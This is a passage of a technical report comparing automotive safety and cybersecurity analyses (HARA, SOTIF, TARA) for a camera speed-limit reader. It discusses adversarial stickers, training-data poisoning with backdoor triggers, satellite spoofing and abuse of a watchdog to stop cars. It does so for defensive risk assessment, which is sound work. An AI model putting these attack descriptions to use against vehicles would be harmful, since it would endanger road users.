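ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement. Organisations must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up channels for exchanging relevant information. ISO/SAE give three examples of what the teams could exchange:

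- threat scenarios and information about hazards
- cybersecurity goals and safety goals
- cybersecurity requirements that conflict or compete with safety requirements

The safety and security teams could disagree about how quickly the example car should accept a new speed limit. The safety team may want the car to slow down as soon as it reads a lower limit, while the security team may want it to wait for several matching readings so that a sticker is less likely to fool it.

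These rules require the teams to communicate, but not to produce a joint analysis. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the organisation decides whether and how to integrate cybersecurity into its existing processes. A carmaker could hold regular meetings and still have a TARA whose damage scenarios don't match its HARA.

### Rating the running example

The ratings below are illustrative, like the feasibility scores they build on. The hazardous event is that the car drives at 120 km/h through a stretch of motorway with a limit of 80 km/h and slower traffic ahead. The safety team could rate it as follows:

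- **Severity S3:** hitting slow or stationary traffic at this speed could kill people. The rating assumes that no other function brakes the car in time.
- **Exposure E3:** reduced limits with slower traffic are fairly common on motorways, but the car spends most of its time elsewhere.
- **Controllability C3:** the person in the driver's seat may be doing something else, and the car gives no warning because it hasn't noticed a problem.

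The sum is 9, so the event gets ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues assign the same level to some types of unintended acceleration. The driver of a Level 2 car should be watching the road, so the safety team might choose C2, which would lower the result to ASIL B.

The security team takes S3 from the HARA and rates the impact as severe for both threats. Threat A has high feasibility because an attacker can find a working sticker by trial and error. Threat B has medium feasibility because bribing a labeller is the easiest path. In the standard's example matrix, the risk value is 5 for Threat A and 4 for Threat B.

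| What to record | Safety team (HARA) | Security team (TARA) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared event | 120 km/h in an 80 km/h stretch with slower traffic | The same event, as a damage scenario |
| Cause | A fault, such as a corrupted speed limit in memory | A: altered sign; B: poisoned training data |
| Harm | S3 | Severe, taken from S3 |
| Other ratings | E3 and C3 | Feasibility: A high, B medium |
| Result | ASIL C | Risk value: A 5, B 4 |
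| Goal | No fault makes the car exceed the valid limit | Nobody can corrupt the speed limit through the sign or the training data |

Using the same reference number for the event would help both teams, because a change in one analysis can affect the other. If new crash data led the safety team to lower the severity to S2, the event would drop to ASIL B. The impact would become major, and the risk values would fall to 4 for threat A and 3 for threat B. If the safety team changed only the exposure, from E3 to E4, the event would rise to ASIL D but neither risk value would change.

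The risk values also depend on unresolved questions about feasibility. If the attacker in threat A needs the network's weights and they are confidential, feasibility falls to medium and the risk value falls to 4. If the analyst counts a wait of more than six months for the next software version, threat B has very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. The ASIL stays at C in both cases.

Threat B has the lower risk value even though it could cause the same crash in many cars. The severity classes describe injuries, not the number of vehicles affected, and "severe" is already the highest impact rating. ISO/SAE 21434 also takes the perspective of a single item. An analyst who wants managers to see the difference should record the number of affected cars next to the risk value.

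### Turning a safety mechanism against the car

The shared event shows how an attack can lead to a known hazard. Ma argues that attackers can also use the mechanisms that protect the car from faults. According to Ma, engineers design these mechanisms for random physical faults, and the analysis behind an ASIL doesn't cover deliberately crafted input.

In one of Ma's examples, a car estimates its position from satellite signals and motion sensors. The software has to cope with noisy or weak signals, so it accepts slightly inaccurate measurements as plausible. An attacker sends false satellite signals that look valid. The estimated position gradually drifts, and the planning software follows a map that no longer matches the road. A check for failed components doesn't detect the problem because every component works as its developers intended.

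In Ma's other example, the attacker uses a watchdog, a mechanism that puts the car into a safe state, such as a controlled stop, when it detects an anomaly. An attacker who knows which anomalies trigger the watchdog can create one and stop the car whenever they like. This denial-of-service attack doesn't require a flaw in the driving software.

Both examples apply to the running example if speed control compares the sign with a digital map. If the car always uses the lower of the two limits, an altered sign alone can't make it drive too fast. But the car looks up the map's limit using its estimated position, so an attacker who shifts that position to a stretch with a limit of 120 could make the map's limit match the altered sign. This is harder than using a sticker alone, because the attacker also needs a transmitter and has to fool the positioning software.

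Suppose instead that the car asks the driver to take over when the sign and map disagree, and stops if nobody responds. An attacker then needs only a sticker that causes a disagreement. The map check would prevent the excessive speed but give the attacker a way to stop cars on a motorway.

#### What can a safety engineer reply?

A safety engineer could argue that an unnecessary stop is better than driving on with false information. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, describes a safe state as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". If the carmaker has chosen the safe state well, the attacker causes a delay and perhaps some annoyance. Removing the watchdog would leave the car unprotected against ordinary faults, and so far there is much more evidence of faults than of attacks on automated driving.

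A safe state that stops the car is a good defence if the car stops on the hard shoulder, but a much weaker one if it stops in a traffic lane just after a bend. The carmaker may have accepted that risk because a fault would rarely force a stop in such a place, but an attacker can choose the place and force every passing car to stop there. The forced stop therefore needs its own damage scenario, with a severity rating from the HARA, even though the car's designers consider it a safe state.

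For the drifting position, the engineer could point out that ISO 26262 leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. It would be unfair to criticise a HARA for omitting crafted input if the TARA covers it, but the TARA's findings have to reach the people who design the positioning software. Ma says there is no bug to patch in such cases because the weakness is in the design. The carmaker can still change the design, for example by comparing the satellite position with wheel speed and with landmarks that the camera recognises, so that an attacker would have to fool several sources at once.

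In a TARA, the analyst could ask what triggers each safety mechanism and who could cause it to trigger. In the example car, a disagreement between the sign and the map triggers the map check, and anyone who can reach the sign can create that disagreement.

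## Where does an attack end and a SOTIF problem begin?

Snow on a sign, like a sticker, can make the network's reading disagree with the digital map. If snow hides part of an 80, the network may read another number or miss the sign, and the example car may drive too fast. Because this involves no fault and no attacker, it falls under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). If someone causes the same misreading on purpose, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. The weakness in the network may be identical in both cases, so the safety and security teams have to agree on who analyses what.

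### What does ISO 21448 leave out?

The standard's scope (ISO, 2022) covers both weaknesses in the system itself and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, other road users and "passive infrastructure". A road sign is passive infrastructure, so a snow-covered sign clearly falls within it.

Two exclusions concern deliberate acts, one for cybersecurity threats and the other for feature abuse, which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The 2019 edition, since withdrawn, described feature abuse as intentional alteration of the system's operation (ISO, 2019). Neither wording fits threat A, the altered speed-limit sign, very well, because the attacker changes the sign rather than the system and isn't using the feature. A better example of feature abuse would be a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers it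 as being held.

The exclusion for cybersecurity threats fits better, but ISO describes attacks as "exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", and an engineer could argue that a network's sensitivity to stickers is a performance weakness, not a security vulnerability. That would bring threat A back under passive infrastructure. The more natural reading is that the attack belongs in the TARA because somebody exploits the weakness to do harm. The weakness itself still belongs under ISO 21448 because it would exist without the attacker.

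#### Foreseeable misuse

SOTIF covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, and such misuse can act as a triggering condition. ISO warns about drivers who stop paying attention while using a Level 2 system and drivers who think a function is on when it is off. In the example car, a user who falls asleep would be a plausible case.

Misuse can also come from other road users. A driver might, for instance, cut in front of an automated car because they expect it to brake. The driver acts deliberately and wants to influence the car, but doesn't want a crash. Misuse can therefore be as deliberate as an attack, but it lacks the intent to cause harm.

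### Why frequency matters in SOTIF

In the SOTIF evaluation that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, the team rates a hazard's severity and controllability, as in a HARA, but not its exposure. If both ratings are above zero, the team must compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. The wrong speed limit in the example car is rated S3 and C3, so it needs this comparison.

Carmakers can base the criterion on several principles, for instance that the new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces, or that its safety benefits must outweigh any new risks. They then break the criterion down into targets that they can check in simulations and on the road. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), for example, uses an upper bound on the probability of a collision as its criterion and splits it into bounds on how often the hazardous behaviour may occur in different kinds of scenario.

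This works for snow because nobody chooses where it lands. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million km. Suppose one pattern of snow always makes the network read 80 as 120, but only one sign in 10 million has that pattern when a car passes. If cars pass a speed-limit sign every 2 km on average, the fleet has one such misreading per 20 million km, which is well within the target.

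An attacker can tape the same pattern onto a sign. If 200 cars of that model pass it in a day, all 200 misread it. With snow alone, the fleet would have to drive 4 billion km to produce 200 misreadings.

Adding the attack to the statistics doesn't solve the problem. If the fleet has 100,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day, it covers 1.46 billion km a year. The 200 misreadings add only about 0.14 per million km to the yearly average, so the fleet still meets the target. The average doesn't show that these misreadings all happened where the attacker chose.

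Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) note in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that a carmaker has limited time to find weaknesses before production starts, while attackers have the vehicle's whole life and need to succeed only once.

### Three ways to handle the overlap

#### Divide the work by intent

The simplest solution is to give accidents to the SOTIF team and attacks to the security team. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, follows this division and omits security because SOTIF excludes antagonistic attacks.

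This follows ISO's scope and assigns most causes to a single owner. It also matches how researchers define attacks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) defines an adversarial input as an intentional modification of familiar data that makes a model fail with high confidence.

An image of a sign doesn't show anyone's intentions. Suppose a football supporter puts a club sticker on an 80 speed limit sign and the network reads 120. The supporter placed the sticker on purpose but wasn't trying to fool a car, so this is a SOTIF problem. A SOTIF team used to leaving stickers to the security team could easily overlook it.

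The teams might also work on the same weakness without noticing. If the SOTIF team retrains the network on pictures of snowy signs, somebody should check whether this also makes the network harder to fool with stickers, but no one is responsible for that check when the teams divide the work by intent.

#### Share a list of insufficiencies

The teams could instead share one list of functional insufficiencies, with each team adding its own causes. An entry might be that the network misreads a speed limit when something covers part of the first digit. The SOTIF team would list snow, dirt and faded paint as triggering conditions, while the security team would link the entry to the threat scenario for an altered sign.

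Dede and colleagues give a reason for doing this when they observe that the same technical challenges underlie intentional and unintentional threats, so improvements can help with both. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also focuses on insufficiencies instead of sorting triggering conditions, to find mitigations that work for a wider range of conditions. Its conditions include weather, glare and unusual road users, but the same reasoning could apply to an adversarial sticker.

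When an attacker puts up a convincing fake sign, the network reads it correctly. The teams could still record this in a shared list as a weakness in the specification, because the car acts on any sign that looks genuine. But an intruder who uses a stolen password to replace the network doesn't exploit a functional insufficiency. That threat doesn't fit into the shared list, so the security team still needs threat scenarios of its own.

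One defence may not cover both the natural and the malicious causes in a shared entry. Snow may make the network unsure, in which case the car could ignore the reading or ask the driver to take over. A sticker designed to produce a confident wrong answer would get past that safeguard, so the security team has to test the defence separately. The carmaker also has to control who can read the list, since an attacker could use it as a starting point.

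#### Treat an attack as a triggering condition

A carmaker could go further and have its SOTIF team address adversarial stickers along with conditions such as snow. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) comes close to recommending this. It acknowledges that research on adversarial examples usually counts as cybersecurity, but argues that malicious traffic signs are part of the environment in which automated cars operate, so SOTIF work should take them into account both in design and in monitoring on the road.

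The review also suggests using universal adversarial examples, which are disturbances that work on many different images, to simulate bad weather and sensor failures. This is a good way to find weaknesses, because if a disturbance on one part of a sign fools the network, engineers can look for natural conditions that affect the same part. But since the disturbance was designed to fool the network, its success rate doesn't show how often real snow would cause an error.

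Rating the attack as a triggering condition works much less well. It would require estimating how often an event that depends on an attacker's choice will occur, and the average could hide the attack, as in the calculation above.

Methods for discovering triggering conditions have a similar limit. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that ISO 21448 lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for finding new conditions. They propose one that uses a Bayesian network, which models how factors affect each other's probabilities. Statistical tests pick out scenes for experts, who suggest what might have limited the perception system. The researchers then add the new condition to the model and repeat the tests. The method could reveal an unfamiliar kind of glare, but not a sticker that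 nobody has put up yet.

Listing a sticker only in the SOTIF analysis also creates a legal difficulty, because UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to assess cyber risks and the sticker would be missing from that assessment.

The shared list is the best of the three because it keeps frequency and feasibility separate, and the SOTIF team can still use attack methods in its tests.

### A snow-covered sign beside an altered one

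The natural counterpart of threat A is an 80 sign that snow, dirt or wear has made hard to read.

| Case | Cause | Evidence | Measure of likelihood | Responsible analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural counterpart | Snow, dirt or fading hides part of the number | Test drives and fleet images of worn and snowy signs | How often cars meet such signs and misread them | SOTIF, under ISO 21448 |
| Threat A | Someone alters the sign on purpose | Tests in which people try to fool the car | Attack feasibility, rated high in the example | TARA, under ISO/SAE 21434 |

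Both cases can lead to the same crash, so they share the severity rating S3. Their likelihoods can't be added or ranked against each other, because one is a rate of five misreadings per 100 million km and the other is a rating of "high" based on a judgement about effort. This makes it hard for a manager to put both cases in a single list of priorities.

The teams can still share evidence. If fleet images show that snow on the left half of an 80 sign often causes errors, the security analyst knows where an attacker might place a sticker. That attacker would need less time to find a working design, which could raise the feasibility rating. The SOTIF team, in turn, can search the fleet images for natural marks that resemble a successful sticker.

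Some defences help with only one of the causes. ISO's measures for SOTIF include restricting a function and handing control back to the driver. The example car could do either in heavy snow, because it can detect the weather before it reaches the sign, but it would have no such warning of a sticker on a clear day. Checking the sign against the digital map could help in both cases, if the map has the right limit.

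### Counted twice or owned by nobody

An analyst can unintentionally bring SOTIF problems into a TARA because ENISA's threat list also includes accidents. Suppose the analyst adapts one of these accidental threats into "weather makes a sign unreadable". The TARA then requires a feasibility rating. Snow involves no expertise, confidential knowledge or equipment, so the analyst might give it 0 points in the attack-potential table. That means high feasibility and, with a severe impact, a risk value of 5.

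The number looks like the rating for threat A, but it doesn't measure how often snow covers a sign. Pavlitska and colleagues also include threats without an attacker in their TARA, and they include crafted inputs in both their HARA and their TARA, so either analysis can extend into the other's subject.

Once the SOTIF team analyses the same snowy sign, the carmaker has counted one cause twice. The cause may have a different priority in each analysis, or the carmaker may pay for two defences when one would be enough. If engineers fix the problem but close only the SOTIF entry, the TARA will still show a risk of 5.

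The opposite mistake, where neither team analyses a case, is more dangerous, and it can happen even when both teams follow their own standards. Suppose roadworkers tape over an 80 speed limit sign and the wind pulls off half the tape. The security analyst deletes the case because nobody meant any harm. The SOTIF team never considers it because they started from a list of weather and lighting conditions.

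Dede and colleagues separate the two kinds of threat more clearly. They define unintentional threats as side effects of well-meant uses, including failures in critical situations that were poorly represented in the training data. They limit their report to intentional threats. An analyst who uses only that report will avoid counting snow as an attack but won't get any accidental cases to pass on to the SOTIF analysis.

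A practical solution is for the security analyst to refer each catalogue entry that describes an accidental failure to the SOTIF team, and to remove it from the TARA only after that team has accepted it and given it a reference number.

### Labelling errors and threat B

Threat B, the poisoned training data, has no counterpart as simple as snow. Snow affects a trained network through the camera, and the error ends when the snow melts or the car has passed. Poisoning changes the network itself, so an attacker can plant a trigger in one year and use it in the next.

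The natural cause closest to a backdoor attack is labelling error. A tired worker's random errors are spread over many kinds of sign, so correct labels usually outnumber them for each kind. A bribed worker puts all the wrong labels on images with the same backdoor trigger, such as a yellow square, so there are no correctly labelled images with that trigger to outweigh them.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images of signs and 1% of the labels are wrong by accident. An attacker then mislabels another 200 images, which raises the error rate to 1.2%. If the carmaker checks a random sample of 1,000 images, it should expect to find about 12 errors instead of 10, a difference too small to notice. Grouping the errors by what the signs look like would be more useful than counting them.

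Systematic labelling errors resemble poisoning more closely. If the labelling instructions don't cover speed limits that apply only to lorries, every worker may label them as general limits. The network then makes the same mistake with every such sign. Nobody intended the error, but an attacker who discovers it could use it like a backdoor.

In the "BO" version of threat B, the labels are correct, so a search for labelling errors won't find anything. A better natural comparison is the round sticker that some lorries carry to show their own maximum speed. Workers would correctly label it as not a road speed limit, and the network might learn to ignore real signs that look similar. Both cases come from an unfortunate selection of examples.

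The SOTIF team should analyse accidental errors in labels and data selection, while the TARA covers errors that someone causes on purpose. The two teams can share many of the checks. But the security team also has to know who could change the labels or influence which images the fleet sends back, which it can't learn from an error rate.

### What does ISO/PAS 8800 add?

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800; ISO, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before a full standard is ready. Applying it mainly produces an assurance argument, which explains with evidence why the AI parts of a particular vehicle are safe enough. Hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope, so it doesn't replace the HARA or the SOTIF analysis.

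#### Robustness

Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness among the model-related safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800, along with generalisation, reliability and predictability. A draft that ISO (2024) circulated in August 2024 has sections on robust learning, on adding varied training data and on inputs unlike the training data. This gives the SOTIF team a place to record that small changes to a sign can fool the network, and a reason to set a limit on how often that may happen.

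Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of such a requirement for a network that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The network's accuracy must not fall by 1% or more under ordinary disturbances: a satellite position that is off by up to 5 metres, a blurred or noisy camera image, or light to moderate rain or fog. A network could meet this requirement and still fail against a sticker, because an attacker looks for the few inputs that barely affect average accuracy.

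A worst-case measure would be more useful to the security team. The 2025 review of adversarial examples describes one method, randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the answers. This gives a probabilistic guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result, whether the change comes from an attacker or from the weather. But a sticker can change a small part of the image a great deal, so it may exceed the limit. The safety and security teams could still use the same guarantee if both check which changes it covers.

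According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, but existing standards don't provide this for Level 3 systems. The maker of the Level 3 example car would therefore have to work out for itself how many misread signs are acceptable before it could decide whether the network is robust enough.

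#### Data and retraining

The specification is more useful on labelling errors. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, it sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. At several stages, developers look for insufficiencies in the data that could make the system unsafe. They also link each safety requirement for the AI to the matching requirements for the data. For example, if the network must read 80 signs in snow, the dataset must contain enough correctly labelled pictures of them.

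When developers modify an AI system, somebody has to approve it again before it goes back into use. That would be a good time to repeat the TARA.

#### The interface with security

ISO/PAS 8800 has much less structure for working with the security team. None of its clause or annex titles mentions security, and its table of related publications includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/SAE 21434. A dataset analysis might find suspicious labels, but the specification has no separate clause on passing them to a security analyst.

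Wooderson and colleagues likewise discuss ISO/PAS 8800 as a safety document and list standards for AI security separately. Two of these, a European standard on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI, were at an early stage in August 2025. They also explain that ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, so a carmaker that uses both still has to maintain the communication channels between safety and security that ISO 26262 requires, but has to decide for itself what the teams share through them. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so a later edition could specify this exchange in more detail.

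## What did published analyses of safety and security together find?

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine safety and security analysis. Three of the proposals rate attacks on camera perception, and each puts at least one in its highest risk group. But the ratings are mostly the researchers' own judgements, and no study seems to have traced a threat listed in MITRE ATLAS or the ENISA reports through to a hazard.

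### Starting from the weaknesses of neural networks

Pavlitska and colleagues carried out a HARA and a TARA side by side for a camera perception module in a vehicle with Level 3 or higher automation. They used the same item definition for both analyses.

They derive their threats from five limitations of neural networks, rather than from a catalogue, by working out how each limitation could cause an accident or help an attacker. The five are poor generalisation, high computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

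They name six assets but analyse only three: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network and the perception outputs. They leave out the runtime environment, the calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline, because the five limitations don't affect these directly. Leaving out the pipeline is a problem for threat B, the poisoned fleet data. They do analyse poisoning as a threat to the network's behaviour, but without the pipeline it is easy to overlook who can access the images and labels.

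The table shows their feasibility and risk ratings.

| Limitation | Threat as rated | Feasibility and reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the model fail | Medium: rare input | High |
| Generalisation | A shift in the data causes a missed detection | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
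| Efficiency | Late outputs affect planning | Low: internal issue | Low |
| Explainability | An attacker causes a wrong output that is hard to trace | Medium: gap in traceability | Medium |
| Plausibility | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | An attacker puts a crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High |
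| Robustness | An attacker uploads manipulated training images | High: easy to inject | High |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: attacker must be nearby | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues first describe these threats with an attacker, such as somebody who deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car, but the first four rows name no attacker at the rating stage. A reason like "rare input" concerns how often something happens, not how much effort it takes. Without an attacker, an unfamiliar object is a SOTIF problem, but the workflow has no SOTIF analysis.

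The last two rows are close to the running example, but they rank the two threats in the opposite order. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as easier than the sticker, whereas the illustrative attack potential scores gave threat A (the altered sign) high feasibility and threat B (poisoning) medium. "Easy to inject" may be true of a public dataset that anyone can add to, but it is less convincing for a carmaker's private images, where the attacker has to bribe a labeller or fool the fleet. The sticker's medium rating seems to come from the attacker's need to be nearby, which is a small obstacle beside a public road.

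Some limitations matter more for security than for safety. The analysis gives implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, a fairly low safety impact, and rates their controllability as C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. But an attacker could trigger such outputs on purpose to mislead the planning software. Lack of explainability isn't directly hazardous, but it makes faults harder to find and attacks easier to hide. Poor generalisation and lack of robustness are serious for both safety and security.

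Pavlitska and colleagues say their ratings are subjective and based on their own judgement, not on incident data or a wider group of experts. They use a scale of low, medium and high instead of the standard's scales, and their tables rate the feasibility of threat scenarios without giving attack paths. A carmaker could use the five limitations to look for missing threats, but would have to rate those threats again for its own car.

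### Two methods applied to one camera system

In *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) applied two methods to a single system, software that classifies the objects in a car's camera images, and then combined the methods. Ghosh and three colleagues first published the approach in 2023.

#### The ISO/SAE 21434 analysis

Ghosh identified seven assets, including the camera's view, the raw images, the hardware and the classification code. Ghosh used STRIDE to find 23 threats to them. The six damage scenarios include injury, disrupted traffic and the leak of sensitive images.

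Ghosh calculates the risk value *R* from the impact *I* and the feasibility *F*:

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*

Impact is 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. Feasibility is 0 for very low, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. With the ratings from the running example, threat A gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and threat B gets 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, which match the values in the standard's example matrix. The results differ for a severe impact with very low feasibility, where the formula gives 1 and the matrix gives 2.

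A sticker on the camera lens scores 4 points for attack potential, so its feasibility is high and its safety risk is 5. Another attack shines light at the camera to create flare or ghost images. Its points add up to 34, which is very low feasibility on the scale Ghosh uses, but the table incorrectly labels it medium. The medium label leads to a safety risk of 4. With the correct label, the risk would be 1 if there were no easier attack path.

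#### The STPA-Sec analysis

STPA-Sec is a security version of systems-theoretic process analysis, a safety method that looks for ways in which control of a system can go wrong. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and works back to their causes. One chain in Ghosh's analysis is close to threat A:

1. **Loss:** somebody dies or is injured.
2. **Hazard:** the car doesn't stop or steer appropriately when an object is in its path.
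3. **Insecure element:** an object in the scene has the wrong appearance.
4. **Cause:** someone has changed the object with tape, paint or a mask.

Ghosh lists 27 example causes, including images projected onto an object or the camera lens. The three hazards don't include driving too fast, so an analyst would have to add it for threat A.

#### What did each method add?

STPA-Sec included the scene outside the car, because Ghosh's model treats objects on the road as elements of the system. It also distinguished wrong outputs from outputs that come too early or too late, so a correct classification that arrives after the car should have braked is a separate hazard.

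The ISO/SAE 21434 analysis supplied the impact and feasibility ratings, which STPA-Sec lacks. It also used STRIDE, which gave a more detailed view of attacks on the software. It recorded the leak of sensitive images as damage to privacy, a loss that isn't among the examples in the STPA-Sec analysis.

The analyses may differ on road objects more because of how Ghosh drew the system than because of the standard, which doesn't exclude them. Ghosh even mentions tape on a traffic sign when explaining the feasibility scores. Still, STPA-Sec makes the sign harder to overlook. Neither analysis lists training data among its assets or example causes, so an analyst using either one could miss threat B.

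#### The combined method

The combined method uses STPA-Sec to find threats, STRIDE to sort them and an extended version of the standard's approach to rate them. Ghosh adds a sixth attack potential factor that measures how well the classifier copes with normal, unusual and adversarial inputs. A more robust classifier gets more points, which lowers the attack feasibility rating.

This lets a carmaker use its test results in the rating, but it could count robustness twice. If a network resists most stickers, the attacker needs more time and expertise to find one that works, and the rating already includes both. The factor could also mislead for threat B, because a network with a backdoor could do well in the tests, which would make the poisoning look harder than it was.

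The new risk formula also takes account of whether people can detect and control the attack:

*R* = (1 + *I* × *F*) / (1 + *C* + *D*)

*C* is controllability and *D* is detectability, and each ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the numerator is 5. If the attack is impossible to control or detect, the risk stays at 5. If a map check raises detectability to 1, the risk falls to 2.5, which is below the level at which many organisations act. One optimistic judgement about the map check could therefore remove threat A from the list of risks to treat.

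Ghosh also bases impact on the type of object involved, such as a person, animal or vehicle, and on how often such objects are present. This works for an attack that hides a pedestrian, but less well for one on a speed-limit sign, because the harm then depends on what the car hits afterwards. The presence rating has the same weakness as exposure in a HARA.

Ghosh describes the ratings in the comparison as examples, some based on the standard's guidance and others only suggestions. Benyahya and colleagues comment that the method deals with threats specific to perception but complicates the risk calculation.

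### TARA 2.0 and vehicles without a driver

Benyahya and colleagues designed the TARA 2.0 method for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. They kept it separate from the safety assessment to concentrate on cybersecurity and privacy, so it has no HARA. It still has to address the safety question of what changes when nobody in the vehicle can take over.

The researchers demonstrated it on the main automated-driving computer of a Level 4 vehicle for public transport. A Microsoft threat-modelling tool produced 550 threats based on STRIDE. The researchers removed duplicates and threats that existing controls handled, which left 40 threat scenarios. They also applied LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. They then worked through two scenarios in detail, one involving false satellite positions and the other data that could be linked to a person, with 13 attack paths in total.

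The two paths that Benyahya and colleagues considered most critical both involved false positions. Neither path goes through the camera, but false positions could also defeat the example car's map check. They acknowledge that the tool's automotive template doesn't fully cover autonomous driving, which may be one reason to add a machine-learning catalogue.

#### Where does the missing driver count?

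TARA 2.0 treats the automation level as a sixth factor in attack feasibility. Each factor gets 0 to 3 points, and a lower total means an easier attack. A driver or remote operator who could intervene adds points. For one of the false-position attack paths, moving from Level 4 to Level 5 can raise the feasibility from medium to high.

Other methods account for human control at a different step. TARA+, the 2019 method for automated driving, includes it in the impact rating, and Ghosh divides the whole risk by it. The same driver's control could therefore lower the feasibility, the impact or the final risk, depending on the method.

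Controllability seems to fit best in the impact rating. A driver who brakes in time reduces the harm a sticker causes, but doesn't make the sticker harder to design or put up. Benyahya and colleagues object that TARA+ relies on a driver and so doesn't suit Level 4 and 5 automation. An analyst could answer this by assuming the worst controllability when there is no driver, as Pavlitska and colleagues do. A remote operator complicates this, because they may be able to help with some attacks but not others. The example car has Level 3 automation, which TARA+ covers.

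TARA 2.0 also rates impact for each attack path instead of each damage scenario. Experts weight the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately, from 0 to 10. The weights can raise the rating of privacy attacks, which matters if the fleet's images show people or number plates. But they weaken the link to the HARA, because experts could weight the safety impact 10 for threat A and 5 for threat B even though both lead to the same crash.

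#### Does the objectivity index measure disagreement?

Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven TARA steps they examined depend on expert opinion. Their response is an objectivity index, which is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- how certain the experts are
- whether more than one group carried out the analysis
- whether they used measurable data or automated tools
- how impartial they are, given who employs them

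The index appears as a third axis on the risk chart, so managers can see which ratings deserve more confidence. It doesn't change the impact or feasibility. In the demonstration, the experts received only 0.5 for impartiality because they worked for vehicle manufacturers.

The index provides useful information, but it doesn't measure disagreement. Suppose two teams disagree about whether the attacker in threat A needs four weeks or five, which is enough to change the feasibility from high to low. If the scores are 0.9 for certainty, 1 for the number of groups, 1 for tools and 0.5 for impartiality, the index is 0.85 whether or not the teams agree. The experts also assign the scores, so overconfident experts will get a higher index. Recording each team's rating separately would show the disagreement.

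To validate TARA 2.0, the researchers compared its results with those of an earlier TARA that followed the ordinary approach. The earlier analysis covered a real Level 4 vehicle, but they applied TARA 2.0 to a general reference design. Some of the additional threats could therefore come from the difference in systems rather than the new method.

### Attacks and failures in one matrix

*Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) puts attacks, technical failures and rare driving situations into a single risk matrix. The matrix's 18 entries include adversarial attacks on the camera, lidar trouble in heavy rain and a fallen tree on a highway. Rahim, Ali and Barabady rate the camera attacks as having high likelihood and critical impact, which puts them in the group that needs immediate action.

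A single list of safety and security risks puts the frequency of heavy rain and the likelihood of an attack on the same scale, even if it looks convenient for managers. Rahim and colleagues rate camera attacks as highly likely based on security research and reported cases, but research can show that an attack is possible without showing that it is common.

Likelihood has no visible effect on the priorities in the matrix. All the critical entries need immediate action, all the high-impact entries get high priority and all the medium-impact entries get medium priority. The fallen tree has low likelihood but gets the same priority as the camera attacks. The matrix is therefore weak evidence that camera attacks are more urgent than other critical risks.

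### Has anyone taken a catalogue entry through to a hazard?

A search of the web and research preprints found no study that uses ATLAS entries in an automotive TARA and then traces them to hazards. The search was small and did not separately cover studies based on ENISA's lists, so such a study may exist.

The closest study is the headlamp analysis by Marques and colleagues, who used CAPEC instead of ATLAS and didn't carry out a HARA. They plan to add databases of software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities. These databases could help with the Bluetooth software but probably not with a sticker on a sign.

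Other work covers parts of the route:

- CyCraft's *ATHENA* (2023) presents an automotive attack catalogue alongside ATT&CK and ATLAS, with a case study on ISO/SAE 21434, but tactics for autonomous vehicles were still on its list of future additions.
- DefenseWeaver, the language-model system by Yang and colleagues, rates impact and feasibility, but its vehicle projects didn't include a perception network.
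- Grosse and Alahi rate attacks on learned functions but, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, don't perform a complete TARA.
- THARA, a 2021 method, combines threat and hazard analysis for vehicles from Level 3 upward. Benyahya and colleagues criticise it and similar joint methods for lacking concrete demonstrations.

The table compares the five main analyses.

| Study | System | Source of threats | Link to safety | Main result | Main limit |
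|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Camera perception | Five limitations of neural networks | HARA alongside the TARA | Robustness and generalisation matter most | Authors' own ratings; some threats have no attacker |
| Ghosh | Camera-based object classification | STRIDE and STPA-Sec | Hazards, but no ASIL | STPA-Sec adds road objects and timing | Example values; one mislabelled rating affects the risk |
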